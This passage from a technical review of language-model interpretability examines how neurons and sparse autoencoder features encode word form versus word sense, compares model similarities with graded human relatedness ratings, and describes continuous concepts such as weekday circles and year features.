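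The lexical contribution ratio summarizes the comparison in one number. Its simpler version, which needs no synonyms, is

R = (S_other sense − S_unrelated) / (S_same sense − S_unrelated)

Each S is the average similarity in one condition. The denominator is the extra similarity that two uses have when they share both word and sense, compared with two unrelated words. The numerator is the part of that extra similarity that remains when the word stays the same but the sense changes. For example, with invented averages of 0.60 for the same word in the same sense, 0.45 for the same word in another sense and 0.20 for unrelated words, R = 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63, so nearly two thirds of the extra similarity remains when the sense changes.

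Ait Hou and Hwa's main version also accounts for synonyms, and it is negative if synonyms are more alike than two senses of one word. The two versions change similarly across layers, but their values can differ. The results below use the main version.

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of texts from the 1960s in which people labelled words with WordNet senses. Ait Hou and Hwa started with 494 nouns and verbs that had at least two well-attested senses, and kept 407 after cleaning. Each sense had about ten sentences on average and at most 15. Synonyms were available for only 251 of the words. The nine models range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and include GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2.

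### Word form in neurons

Neuron responses were most similar for the same word in the same sense, followed by the same word in a different sense, synonyms, and unrelated words. Neurons therefore respond more alike to two uses that share only a spelling than to two that share only a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found this general order in all nine models. It also appeared with 20 nouns from Wikipedia, although synonyms and unrelated words became hard to separate in a few late layers.

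In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The high first-layer value is unsurprising, since the starting vectors alone, which ignore context, give a ratio of 0.71. The later decline shows that context separates the senses. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, the ratio instead drops to 0.25 halfway through and then rises to 0.54.

The order of the conditions is more reliable than the size of the ratio. On the Wikipedia nouns, GPT-2's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.57, about twice its final value on SemCor. Some of the overlap may also come from missing context. The measurements appear to use the activation at the target word, which in GPT-2 contains no information from later in the sentence. BERT uses context from both directions, and its ratio does reach a lower minimum than GPT-2's (0.21). A fairer test of GPT-2 would use sentences in which the informative words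 come before the target word.

### Sense-blind and sense-selective units

To find out which units tell two senses apart, Ait Hou and Hwa gave each one a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |m_A − m_B| / s

Here, m_A and m_B are the unit's average strengths on the two senses, and s is the typical spread of its strength within a sense. If the averages are 6 and 5 and strengths within each sense vary by about 4, the index is 0.25, and the unit's strength is a poor guide to which sense a use has. If they vary by only 0.4, the index is 2.5, and the strengths for the two senses hardly overlap. A unit is sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and sense-selective if it is above 2. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons in any layer are sense-selective for a given word.

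Ait Hou and Hwa then examined SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They counted a feature as active on a word if it was active on more than 30% of the uses in at least one sense. It was sense-blind if it was active for both senses with an index below 0.5. They report that 18% to 36% of active features blend senses. Their layer averages for the two dictionaries are:

| Layer | Active features per word, 32k | Sense-blind share, 32k | Active features per word, 128k | Sense-blind share, 128k |
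|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

Making the dictionary four times larger barely changed the share, which rose slightly in four of the five layers. Feature splitting evidently doesn't have to follow the boundaries between senses.

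A larger dictionary may not help, because SAE training rewards features for common words. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran each token through the model by itself, checked which features became active, and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in another widely used GPT-2 SAE mainly reconstruct common single tokens. An activation in a long text is usually close to the one its last few tokens would produce alone, and some tokens are far more common than others, so an SAE can greatly reduce its average error by learning the frequent tokens. They also found that each feature in larger SAEs responded to fewer tokens, so some of the extra capacity goes to individual words, regardless of which sense is meant.

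Estimates of how many features represent word form depend on the definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose strongest activity is concentrated on one complete word. They found 364 in GPT-2, 91% of them in the first layer. When they loosened the thresholds and allowed word fragments, the count rose to 7,171. Even a feature that meets the strict definition could respond to only one sense of a word, since its strongest examples might all be "bank" in the financial sense.

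Changing what an SAE has to predict seems to have more effect than adding features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Qwen3.5-9B averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. By their criteria, 34.8% of a random sample of features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for an SAE trained on single tokens. They also removed cue words such as "wait" and tested whether features could still detect a writer backtracking in an argument. The passage-level SAE found 66% of the cases, and the token-level SAEs found fewer than 5%. This is good evidence that token-level features rely on particular words. But averaging a passage also removes the differences between individual uses of "space", so passage-level SAEs wouldn't be much use for studying those differences.

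Other training methods separate senses while still using single tokens. In *MetaSAEs*, an ordinary feature for Gemma 2 9B covered both a sudden, brief event and the software Adobe Flash. Adding a new training penalty, without enlarging the dictionary, gave the software its own feature. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026), which applies SAEs to document search, gives examples of features that cover several synonyms and others that separate uses of "bank". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such features are.

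### Feature 5132

A sense-blind feature may represent neither the word's form nor its meaning. In the smaller GPT-2 dictionary, feature 5132 is active on 47.5% of inputs and is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words. For comparison, a feature for percentages in the layer 8 dictionary is active on 0.191% of tokens, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features.

A feature that activated regardless of the word could produce a count like 232. If it activated at random on 47.5% of tokens, and each word had ten uses per sense, it would usually pass the 30% activity threshold and have similar average strengths on the two senses. By a rough calculation, it would count as sense-blind for between 180 and 280 of the 407 words, depending on how strictly we read "active for both senses". Feature 5132 belongs in the sense-blind total under Ait Hou and Hwa's rules, but it is therefore poor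 evidence that GPT-2 stores word forms. A corrected count would compare each feature's activity on a word with its activity on everything else.

Features this active might be an accident of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which defines dense features as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions covered by the dense features from the model's activations, and a new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense features. The new SAE learned dense features again when they instead removed the same number of ordinary features. This suggests that dense features reflect something in the model's activations, at least in the late layer they tested.

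Dense features in both GPT-2 and Gemma also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which lets the SAE represent both ends of one scale. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner, so feature 5132 may represent half of a scale on which nearly every token has a position.

Sun and colleagues found that dense features have several functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and some affect how certain the model is about the next word. Others, in early layers, are active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group. Such a feature would be active on all of Ait Hou and Hwa's words and rarely distinguish their senses.

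Another type of feature seems to change its meaning from one text to the next, so no fixed label would fit it. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and asked another model to judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge's answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

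It is unknown which of these types feature 5132 belongs to. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser ones. Labelling feature 5132 from its strongest examples is also risky, because those examples represent so little of its activity. Even ordinary labels can mislead in this way. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) strengthened features labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself, which produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

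### Probing and ablation

Most of the evidence that sense-selective units affect a model's behaviour comes from neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a word's sense from a set of neurons. Probes on sense-selective neurons were right more than 90% of the time, while those on sense-blind neurons were near chance. The near-chance result is informative because weak differences across many sense-blind neurons could have added up to a clear signal, and evidently they didn't.

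The researchers then removed neurons and checked whether GPT-2 still favoured words that fit the sense, such as "loan" after a financial use of "bank" and "shore" after a river bank. With all its neurons, it did so 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. If chance is 50%, the sense-selective neurons account for about a third of the model's success above chance. The rest must come from neurons that are only partly selective or from other parts of the model.

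For ten words, Ait Hou and Hwa also measured whether the damage stayed within one sense. Removing sense-selective neurons in one layer was 5 to 72 times more targeted than removing sense-blind ones. The removals changed overall perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by less than 3 points. We would expect a small effect, since they removed only about 150 neurons from layers with thousands.

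Ait Hou and Hwa recommend avoiding sense-blind features when editing or steering a model with an SAE. This reasonably extends the neuron results, but features may behave differently from neurons. Cho and colleagues removed SAE features that were each tied to a single token, by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation, and measured how strongly the model then predicted that token. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing these features weakened the prediction significantly more than removing comparable features did. Features for word form therefore affect the output, but this measure can't show whether removing one harms both senses of the word or only one.

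The results also depended on who trained the SAE. For 96% to 98% of the features removed from the Llama Scope SAEs, the token's rank in the same layer stayed roughly the same, apparently because other features carried the same information. The figure was 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. So a finding about sense-blind features in one GPT-2 dictionary may not hold for other SAEs.

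### Closely related senses

Ait Hou and Hwa chose senses that are far apart in WordNet. They used Wu–Palmer similarity, which compares two senses by how specific their nearest shared category is. They excluded pairs above 0.50, but the pairs they kept averaged 0.16 and none exceeded 0.22. They also removed 31 common verbs, including "take", "make", "get" and "come", because they regarded the differences between their senses as grammatical. Verbs like these probably have some of the most finely graded meanings in English, and we can't learn from the study how features represent them.

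However, WordNet distance doesn't always match human judgments of relatedness. WordNet places "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat in distant categories, living things and food, but people rate them as closely related. The study may have included some pairs like this, in which case part of the similarity it attributes to spelling could come from shared meaning.

The ratio can't separate word form from meaning. Suppose the senses in the invented example were more closely related, which raised the similarity across senses from 0.45 to 0.51, while spelling contributed exactly as much as before. The simple ratio would rise from 0.63 to 0.78, wrongly suggesting a larger role for word form. Choosing distant senses reduces this problem, but the ratio is still least reliable for words with graded meanings, because their senses are closely related.

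We also cannot simply subtract the word form and study what is left. Ait Hou and Hwa used synonyms to identify directions that encode which word is present. Removing 20 of these directions from GPT-2's 3,072 neuron dimensions lowered the average ratio from 0.65 to 0.41, but it also lowered the similarity between synonyms by 0.05. Removing 50 made the ratio negative and lowered the similarity by 0.12. Ait Hou and Hwa infer that the model stores some shared meaning along the same directions as word form.

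Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy has a similar drawback. Their SAE adds a learned vector for the current token to its reconstruction, so the features don't have to reconstruct the token themselves. The new SAEs were as accurate with about 25% fewer active features, and in a small blind comparison their features seemed more complex. For "lamb", though, the token's vector can absorb anything common to the animal and the meat, including a shared meaning. The features would then mostly describe how the uses differ. That could suit a study of graded similarity, as long as researchers don't treat the missing overlap as evidence that the senses are unrelated.

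The cut-offs create another difficulty. Ait Hou and Hwa describe 0.5 and 2 as conventional limits for small and large effects, but by the usual convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is large. If strengths follow a bell curve, a feature with an index of 0.5 is stronger on a random use of its preferred sense than on a random use of the other about 64% of the time. At an index of 2, this rises to 92%. Features between those values count as neither sense-blind nor sense-selective, and we would expect a feature whose strength follows a gradual range of meanings to fall there. Such a feature could even track the range perfectly and still count as sense-blind if the dictionary divides the range in the wrong place.

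Ten sentences per sense are also too few to measure the index reliably for a single feature, because the standard error is about 0.45. A feature with no real preference would score above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time, and one with a true value of 1 would score below 0.5 about one time in seven. Averages over 407 words are much steadier, but a study of graded meaning depends on the values for particular features and words. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take around 200 sentences per sense.

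A version with closely related senses would need words chosen by human relatedness ratings, from homonyms such as "port" to close pairs such as "lamb". Homonyms would provide the missing baseline because their meanings share little besides spelling. A feature that represents only the word form should be equally active on both senses, however related they are, while one that represents shared meaning should be more active on the second sense as the ratings increase. The contexts would need to be equally similar for homonyms and close pairs, because related senses tend to occur in texts on related topics.

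The synonym condition would also need to change. A feature that is active on both senses of "lamb" should be tested on words such as "sheep" and "mutton". If it is active on those too, spelling can't be the reason. The sentences should include in-between uses, such as "the space between the planets", and the analysis should keep each feature's activation strength on every use instead of sorting features into two classes.

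## Comparison with graded human ratings

Graded ratings can test an SAE only if the language model's own activations follow them. Most of the evidence on activations concerns BERT and ELMo, both from 2018, and none of it involves SAEs.

### Correlations for BERT and ELMo

Researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity between a word's activations in two sentences and check whether it is higher for pairs that people rate as closer in meaning. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) did this for the 672 sentence pairs in its relatedness ratings, including the pairs for "lamb". *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021) used slider ratings for 28 nouns such as "newspaper". *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) compared whole senses instead of single uses. It averaged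 BERT's activations for each WordNet sense of 32 words, then checked the distances between these averages against how far apart students had placed the senses on a screen.

| Study | Material | Model | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Senses of 32 words | BERT Base | 0.57 |
| Trott and Bergen | Uses of 112 words | BERT | 0.58 |
| Trott and Bergen | Uses of 112 words | ELMo | 0.53 |
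| Haber and Poesio | Uses of 28 nouns | BERT Large | 0.69 |
| Haber and Poesio | Uses of 28 nouns | BERT Base | 0.64 |
| Haber and Poesio | Uses of 28 nouns | ELMo | 0.52 |
| Haber and Poesio | Uses of 28 nouns | Word2vec average | 0.21 |

The first three figures are rank correlations and the others are Pearson correlations, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. The Word2vec score comes from averaging the fixed vectors of all the words in each sentence, which shows how much the surrounding words can predict by themselves.

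BERT's activations clearly follow the ratings to some extent, but less closely than people do. In the study by Trott and Bergen, the average rater had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the other raters.

The choice of test words can affect the correlation more than the choice of model. Haber and Poesio had earlier measured a correlation of 0.21 for BERT Base, compared with 0.64 in the table. They attribute the increase to several changes, including more data, new ratings for the noisiest items and the addition of homonyms. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average similarity ratings were 0.17 for homonyms, 0.73 for related senses and 0.89 for uses of a polysemous word in the same sense. A model that could only tell unrelated meanings from the rest would therefore get much of the order of these ratings right.

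### Categories and degrees

A measure can correlate highly with human ratings mostly because it reflects sense categories. Trott and Bergen found that the distances from BERT and ELMo together explained 37% of the variation in average ratings. Whether the dictionaries gave both uses of a word the same sense and whether the word was a homonym or polysemous together explained 66%. Adding the distances raised this to 71%. The distances therefore explained about 15% of the variation that the categories left unexplained, although some of the remainder must be noise in the ratings.

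The correlation is about 0.81 for the categories alone and about 0.61 for the distances. An SAE could outperform BERT on this test by representing only these categories and no differences within them.

Distances in BERT and ELMo also systematically understated how related people judged uses with the same sense to be, and overstated how related they judged unrelated meanings of homonyms to be. An SAE whose features switched on and off at sense boundaries might correct both errors, so its codes could match the ratings better than the activations do. The improvement would be real, but it would come from the categorical part of people's judgments.

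Findings differ on whether BERT separates homonyms from polysemous words. Trott and Bergen found a marginal difference at best, while both Nair and colleagues and Haber and Poesio found a clear one. Trott and Bergen suggest that their sentences were harder because only one word changed between them, whereas Nair and colleagues used existing text. The choice of words probably matters too, since all of Haber and Poesio's polysemous words have senses that refer to closely connected things, such as a newspaper and its publisher, while many of Trott and Bergen's involve metaphor, as in "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere".

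BERT does less well on finer patterns. "Newspaper" and "magazine" can both refer to an object, its contents or an organisation, and people rate the similarities among these senses much the same way for both words. The human ratings for the two words have a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for BERT Large's similarities. Across all such groups of words, Haber and Poesio report correlations of 0.53 for people and 0.27 for BERT Large. The model therefore captures some of the regularity in how people relate senses, but less than the overall correlation of 0.69 might suggest.

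The match was also weaker for words whose uses are spread more evenly over their senses. Nair and colleagues found a correlation of 0.345 for these words, compared with 0.570 for words with a more dominant sense.

Cosine similarity may understate what BERT represents, because it compares whole activations, including parts unrelated to the word's sense. Nair and colleagues trained a classifier to identify senses from activations and measured how often it confused each pair of senses. For the 20 words with enough data, this confusion correlated with the human judgments at 0.649, compared with 0.518 for cosine similarity. The classifier's figure appears to include each sense's match with itself, which would raise the correlation. Even so, a fair comparison with an SAE should allow for the possibility that only part of an activation is relevant to sense.

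### Changes within a single sense

Context can change a word's meaning without changing its dictionary sense. *CoSimLex* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of butter, margarine and olive oil. In a baking recipe, butter seems close to margarine because both are solid. In a text about vegan cooking, margarine seems closer to olive oil because both come from plants.

Their dataset contains pairs of different words, and each pair appears in two Wikipedia passages. For 61% of the 341 English pairs, the passage made a statistically significant difference to the similarity ratings. The average similarity rating for "water" and "ice" was 2.57 in one passage and 8.13 in the other.

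This design allows a test that measures only sensitivity to context. The researcher calculates how much a model's similarity score for each word pair changes between the two passages and correlates this with the change in the human ratings. A model that ignores context gives a pair the same score in both passages, so representing water and ice as related in general doesn't improve its result.

However, the dataset favours the kinds of context that ELMo and BERT respond to, because Armendariz and colleagues used those models to find passages in which the similarity of the two words was especially high or low. An expert then picked two of these passages.

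*SemEval-2020 Task 3* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that used these ratings. Some of the 15 submissions clearly outperformed the baselines. Hardly any did well in several languages, or at predicting both the ratings and the changes in them, so success at one kind of graded judgment evidently doesn't guarantee success at another.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

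A more recent competition, CoMeDi, used pairs of contexts containing the same word. People had rated how close the word's two meanings were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). According to *Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task* (2025), a paper from one of the teams, the first task was to predict the median rating for each pair. The second was to rank the pairs by how much the raters disagreed.

The two tasks measure different things. If six raters give a pair a 1 and two give it a 4, the median is 1, the same as if all eight had given it a 1. But the average difference between two raters is 1.29 points in the first case and zero in the second.

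*CoMeDi Shared Task* (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems predicted median ratings relatively well but had much more difficulty predicting disagreement between raters. Most systems relied on models optimised separately for the binary same-or-different question, and the scores from these models are evidently useful for more than two categories. However, a trained system shows only that graded judgments can be extracted from a model. The distances between the model's original activations may follow the ratings less closely.

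In their slides, the organisers, Schlechtweg and colleagues, note that the best system for the binary WiC task reached 77.9% accuracy, close to the human figure of 80%. But they call the task an "inadequate simplification", which is why they wanted a graded one.

Newer general-purpose models don't necessarily do better on WiC. *SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families with up to 70 billion parameters, and the best reached about 70%. Each model wrote a dictionary-style definition for each use of a word, and a separate model judged whether the two definitions were similar enough to count as the same sense, using a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5. Because the scores depend on that threshold and on how well a model writes definitions, they are weak evidence about activations. They also don't address graded ratings.

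### Finding senses by clustering

If activations formed clear groups that matched word senses, a clustering program should be able to find them without a dictionary, a task called word sense induction. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested several methods on nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor. They kept the natural mixture of words with one sense and words with several, whereas earlier tests had mostly used words with many senses. None of the unsupervised methods did better than putting every use of a word in one group.

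That baseline is strong partly because of the scoring. The main measure, B-cubed, calculates precision and recall for each use of a word and averages them. Precision is the share of uses in the same group that have the same sense, and recall is the share of uses with the same sense that are in the same group. Suppose a word has 90 uses in one sense and 10 in another. Putting all 100 uses in one group gives an average precision of 0.82, perfect recall and an F1 of 0.90. A program that separates the two senses perfectly but also splits the common one in half has perfect precision, an average recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71.

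The best earlier system scored 0.73 on this measure. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.64 when prompted directly to group the uses. It fell short partly because the Llama models tended to stop following the task after about 300 examples. Adding information from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, improved on the previous best system by 3.3%.

These results fit the view that many words have no clear clusters of uses, but they don't establish it. A program can also fail because the reference senses are too fine or too coarse for it, a bias that Mosolova and colleagues acknowledge. If several SAE features each covered part of one common word sense, they would score badly for the same reason.

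Haber and Poesio clustered BERT Large's activations, with mixed results. The clusters consistently matched the animal and meat senses of words like "lamb", but not the drink and container senses of words like "beer". For "newspaper", the organisation and the physical object fell into separate clusters, and uses referring to its contents were split between the two. Testing whether those uses are intermediate in meaning would require human similarity ratings.

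### Sparse codes and ratings

A non-exhaustive search found no studies that correlate SAE codes with graded ratings of word uses. The closest match was PS-Eval, by Minegishi and colleagues, which has binary labels. Whether SAE codes preserve the graded structure in activations therefore remains open.

In *CHRONOLENS*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) compared sparse features with gradual changes in language. They applied crosscoders to parliamentary speeches and related texts in five languages, dating from 1803 to 2026. Crosscoders are relatives of SAEs that compute one shared code for several inputs and rebuild each input with its own decoder. The team measured how far the average code moved from decade to decade and compared this with changes in statistics about grammar, meaning and language use. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for the crosscoder, 0.29 for the original sentence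 vectors and 0.28 for an SAE trained on all the languages together.

The result shows that sparse features can follow gradual change when researchers average them over many sentences. But the SAE did no better than the dense vectors, so sparsity alone can't explain the crosscoder's advantage. The study also used whole sentences, so it can't show whether features follow the uses of a particular word. Its statistics came from automatic grammatical analysis and word lists, and it included no human similarity ratings.

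### Three uses on a circle

Even a perfect SAE could fail a test that compares only codes. For example, three uses of a word might lie at 0°, 60° and 120° on a circle of radius 1, with people rating neighbouring uses as more alike than the two ends. If the SAE has one feature pointing exactly at each use, the codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are all equally far apart.

| Pair of uses | Invented rating | Cosine of codes | Cosine of rebuilt activations |
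|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60° and 120° | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0° and 120° | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

No two codes share an active feature, so all three pairs look equally unrelated, but the rebuilt activations put the pairs in the right order. The SAE has kept the graded structure in the directions of the features, not in the list of which features are active.

The formula for the rebuilt activations makes this clear. If two uses have feature strengths f and g, and we leave out the decoder's offset, the dot product of their rebuilt activations is

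x̂ · ŷ = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The last factor measures how similar two features' directions are. Comparing codes directly amounts to setting this factor to 1 when i and j are the same feature and 0 otherwise, which treats any two different features as unrelated. This could be another reason codes were further apart than activations in PS-Eval.

In-between uses restore some of the grading. A use at 30° can have a strength of 0.58 on each of the first two features. Its code then has a cosine of 0.71 with the codes at 0° and 60°, and 0 with the code at 120°. The codes reflect that 30° is close to 0° and 60°, but still not that 0° is closer to 60° than to 120°. Codes produced by tiling can therefore track small differences in meaning while losing larger ones.

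### Designing a graded test

A test of real SAEs would start with several uses of each word and a human rating for every pair of uses, in sentences that suit the model. Haber and Poesio had to leave out GPT-2 because their sentences began with phrases like "The newspaper", so its activations for the phrase were identical in every use. Many of the sentences in *RAW-C* avoid this by putting the informative word first, as in "He saw a furry bat". Ordinary text would need a second mention of the word after the context, as in PS-Eval.

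The researcher would calculate the cosine similarity of each pair's activations, codes and rebuilt activations, then compute the rank correlation of each of these three measures with the ratings. Rank correlation is suitable because models' similarity scores tend to fall in a narrow part of the scale. BERT Large's average similarity was 0.84 for related senses and 0.64 for homonyms, a much smaller gap than in people's ratings (0.73 and 0.17). Calculating the correlation separately for each word and then averaging the results is also better, because differences between words could otherwise hide a failure to order the uses of a single word.

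The three correlations would help locate a failure. If the activations and rebuilt activations follow the ratings but the codes don't, the grading is in the relationships between features, as in the circle example. If only the original activations follow them, the SAE has lost the relevant information, and the researcher can look for it in the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

A single correlation still can't distinguish a graded code from one that divides a word's uses into groups. Take the earlier chain of four uses, A to D, with ratings of 4 for neighbours, 2 for uses two steps apart and 1 for the two ends. Suppose an SAE has one on-or-off feature for A and B and another for C and D. The cosine between codes is then 1 for A–B and C–D, and 0 for every other pair. These cosines have a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, about as high as the best figures for BERT, even though B–C, rated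 4, has the same cosine as A–D, rated 1.

One can check for clusters by repeating the calculation within groups and across them. In this example, the four pairs that span different groups have ratings of 4, 2, 2 and 1, but the codes give all of them a similarity of 0. A code that represents degrees should rank these pairs in roughly the same order as the ratings. Homonyms may have little such order, in which case an on-or-off code would be correct.

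The test also needs baselines. One is the activations themselves, which show how much graded structure was available to the SAE. The target word's form can't rank the pairs because it is the same in all of them, so a more useful second baseline is the average of fixed vectors for the words in each sentence. If SAE codes did no better than this average, their similarities might reflect only which other words appear nearby.

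The third baseline is a dictionary of random directions, and it may be surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose it has a very large number of features and keeps every positive reading. For two activations at an angle of θ, measured in radians, the cosine of their codes is then approximately

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

This falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the angle grows, so the random codes rank pairs in the same order as the activations. For the three uses on the circle, the values are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.11. Random features would therefore pass a test that the three perfectly placed features fail. A fair version of the random codes would have the same number of features as the SAE and the same number active at once. If the SAE did no better than these codes, its correlation would not be evidence that training had found features that match the word's meaning.

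Searching for individual features that match the ratings can also turn up matches by chance. Ten uses make 45 pairs, and even if the pairs were independent, an irrelevant feature's correlation with the ratings would typically vary by about 0.15 around zero. The best of 1,000 such features would reach nearly 0.5 by chance, close to some of the published correlations for BERT. The researcher should therefore choose features on one set of uses and test them on another, with enough words to show whether the result holds beyond a few favourable cases.

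## Continuous concepts in a large language model

Nobody seems to have compared SAE codes with graded ratings of a word's uses, but researchers have studied features for concepts such as weekdays, years and temperatures. These concepts are easier to study than word meanings because researchers already know the order of their values.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the best-known example, a circle for the days of the week, in two language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They wanted to know whether some concepts need several dimensions at once. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation of its space splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because each can vary without the other, and dog breeds might be reducible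 because a dog has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

They used SAEs to search for such shapes. They reasoned that an SAE will learn many features with similar directions for one irreducible shape, so they grouped features by the cosine similarity of their directions. They rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In GPT-2, three of 1,000 groups each produced a circle, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. All three GPT-2 groups ranked in the top 30 on a measure of irreducibility, but Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable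 groups.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains most of what the model needs for this task. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

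Activations for the days bunched at the corners of a heptagon, leaving the circles mostly empty between them. Engels and colleagues therefore tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B. The activation for the early phrase shifted towards Sunday and the one for the late phrase towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

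### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues studied a wider range of concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, using the residual stream at layer 19 of 32:

| Concept | Shape of the activations | Examples | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Paraboloid (a curved bowl) | About 900 | A colour's hex code |
| Temperature | Line | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" |
| Age | Line | 99 | "They are … years old." |
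| Place | Branching tree | About 4,000 | Coordinates and a country |
| Weekday | Circle | 420 | A time of day and a weekday |
| Year | Helix | 199 | "The date is …" |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 | Sentences from an earlier study |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 | WikiText |
| Political bias | One continuous dimension | Varies | Statements adapted with GPT-5 |

They trained 25 SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens of general text. The types were the standard version with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of activations. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features. The main analysis used only the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

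As with their artificial data, the researchers measured how well they could rebuild each concept's activations as they selected more features. Averaged over all the concepts and SAEs, the scores kept rising and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions each shape needs. If an SAE captured the weekday circle with a small fixed group, its score would stop rising after two to four features. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs dilute continuous concepts, spreading each one over many overlapping features. The average doesn't show whether the SAEs capture a simple line, such as temperature, better than a circle or a helix.

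An SAE could also pass the 85% threshold and still lose fine distinctions, such as the difference between 70 and 71 degrees, if they account for only a tiny part of an activation's variance.

### Features for years

Plotting a feature's strength against the value of a concept gives a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. Bhalla and colleagues plotted these curves for calendar years, using the ten most important features in each SAE. Most features were active over limited, overlapping ranges of years, and their strengths rose and fell smoothly. In most SAEs, some features followed the year's final digit and peaked every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

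The year 1987 might therefore activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. It takes both to identify the year. With this arrangement, just 30 features can distinguish 200 years, with ten for the final digits and 20 for the decades.

The label "years ending in 7" would be accurate for the first feature and would probably do well in an automatic test. But it would leave out that the feature helps to locate a point in time, because that depends on which decade feature is active with it. It would also leave out any weaker activity on 1986 and 1988. If the strongest examples all mentioned 1997, the label might name only that year.

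These features also complicate comparisons between codes. The year 1987 shares its digit feature with 1887 and its decade feature with 1986, so both years could look about equally similar to 1987 even though 1887 is a century away. The final digit may matter partly because Llama 3 models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the last activation comes from the "7". Some of the digit features could therefore represent the written form more than the date, much as a feature for "space" can represent the word and not its meaning.

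Weekday features look more like a list of separate days. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points in the space around the weekday circle, coloured each one by its strongest feature, and found that features specialised in single days. The TopK SAE tended to divide the space by angle and the standard SAE by straight lines, so the boundaries between features partly reflect the SAE's design.

### Steering along the circle

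Bhalla and colleagues also changed activations directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the average activation for each weekday and chose evenly spaced points on the straight line between neighbouring averages. They shifted the activation of a base prompt to each point, asked "What day is it?" and recorded the probability of each day's name. Between Wednesday and Thursday, the probabilities changed smoothly. They did the same with temperature words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot", and the probabilities again changed smoothly.

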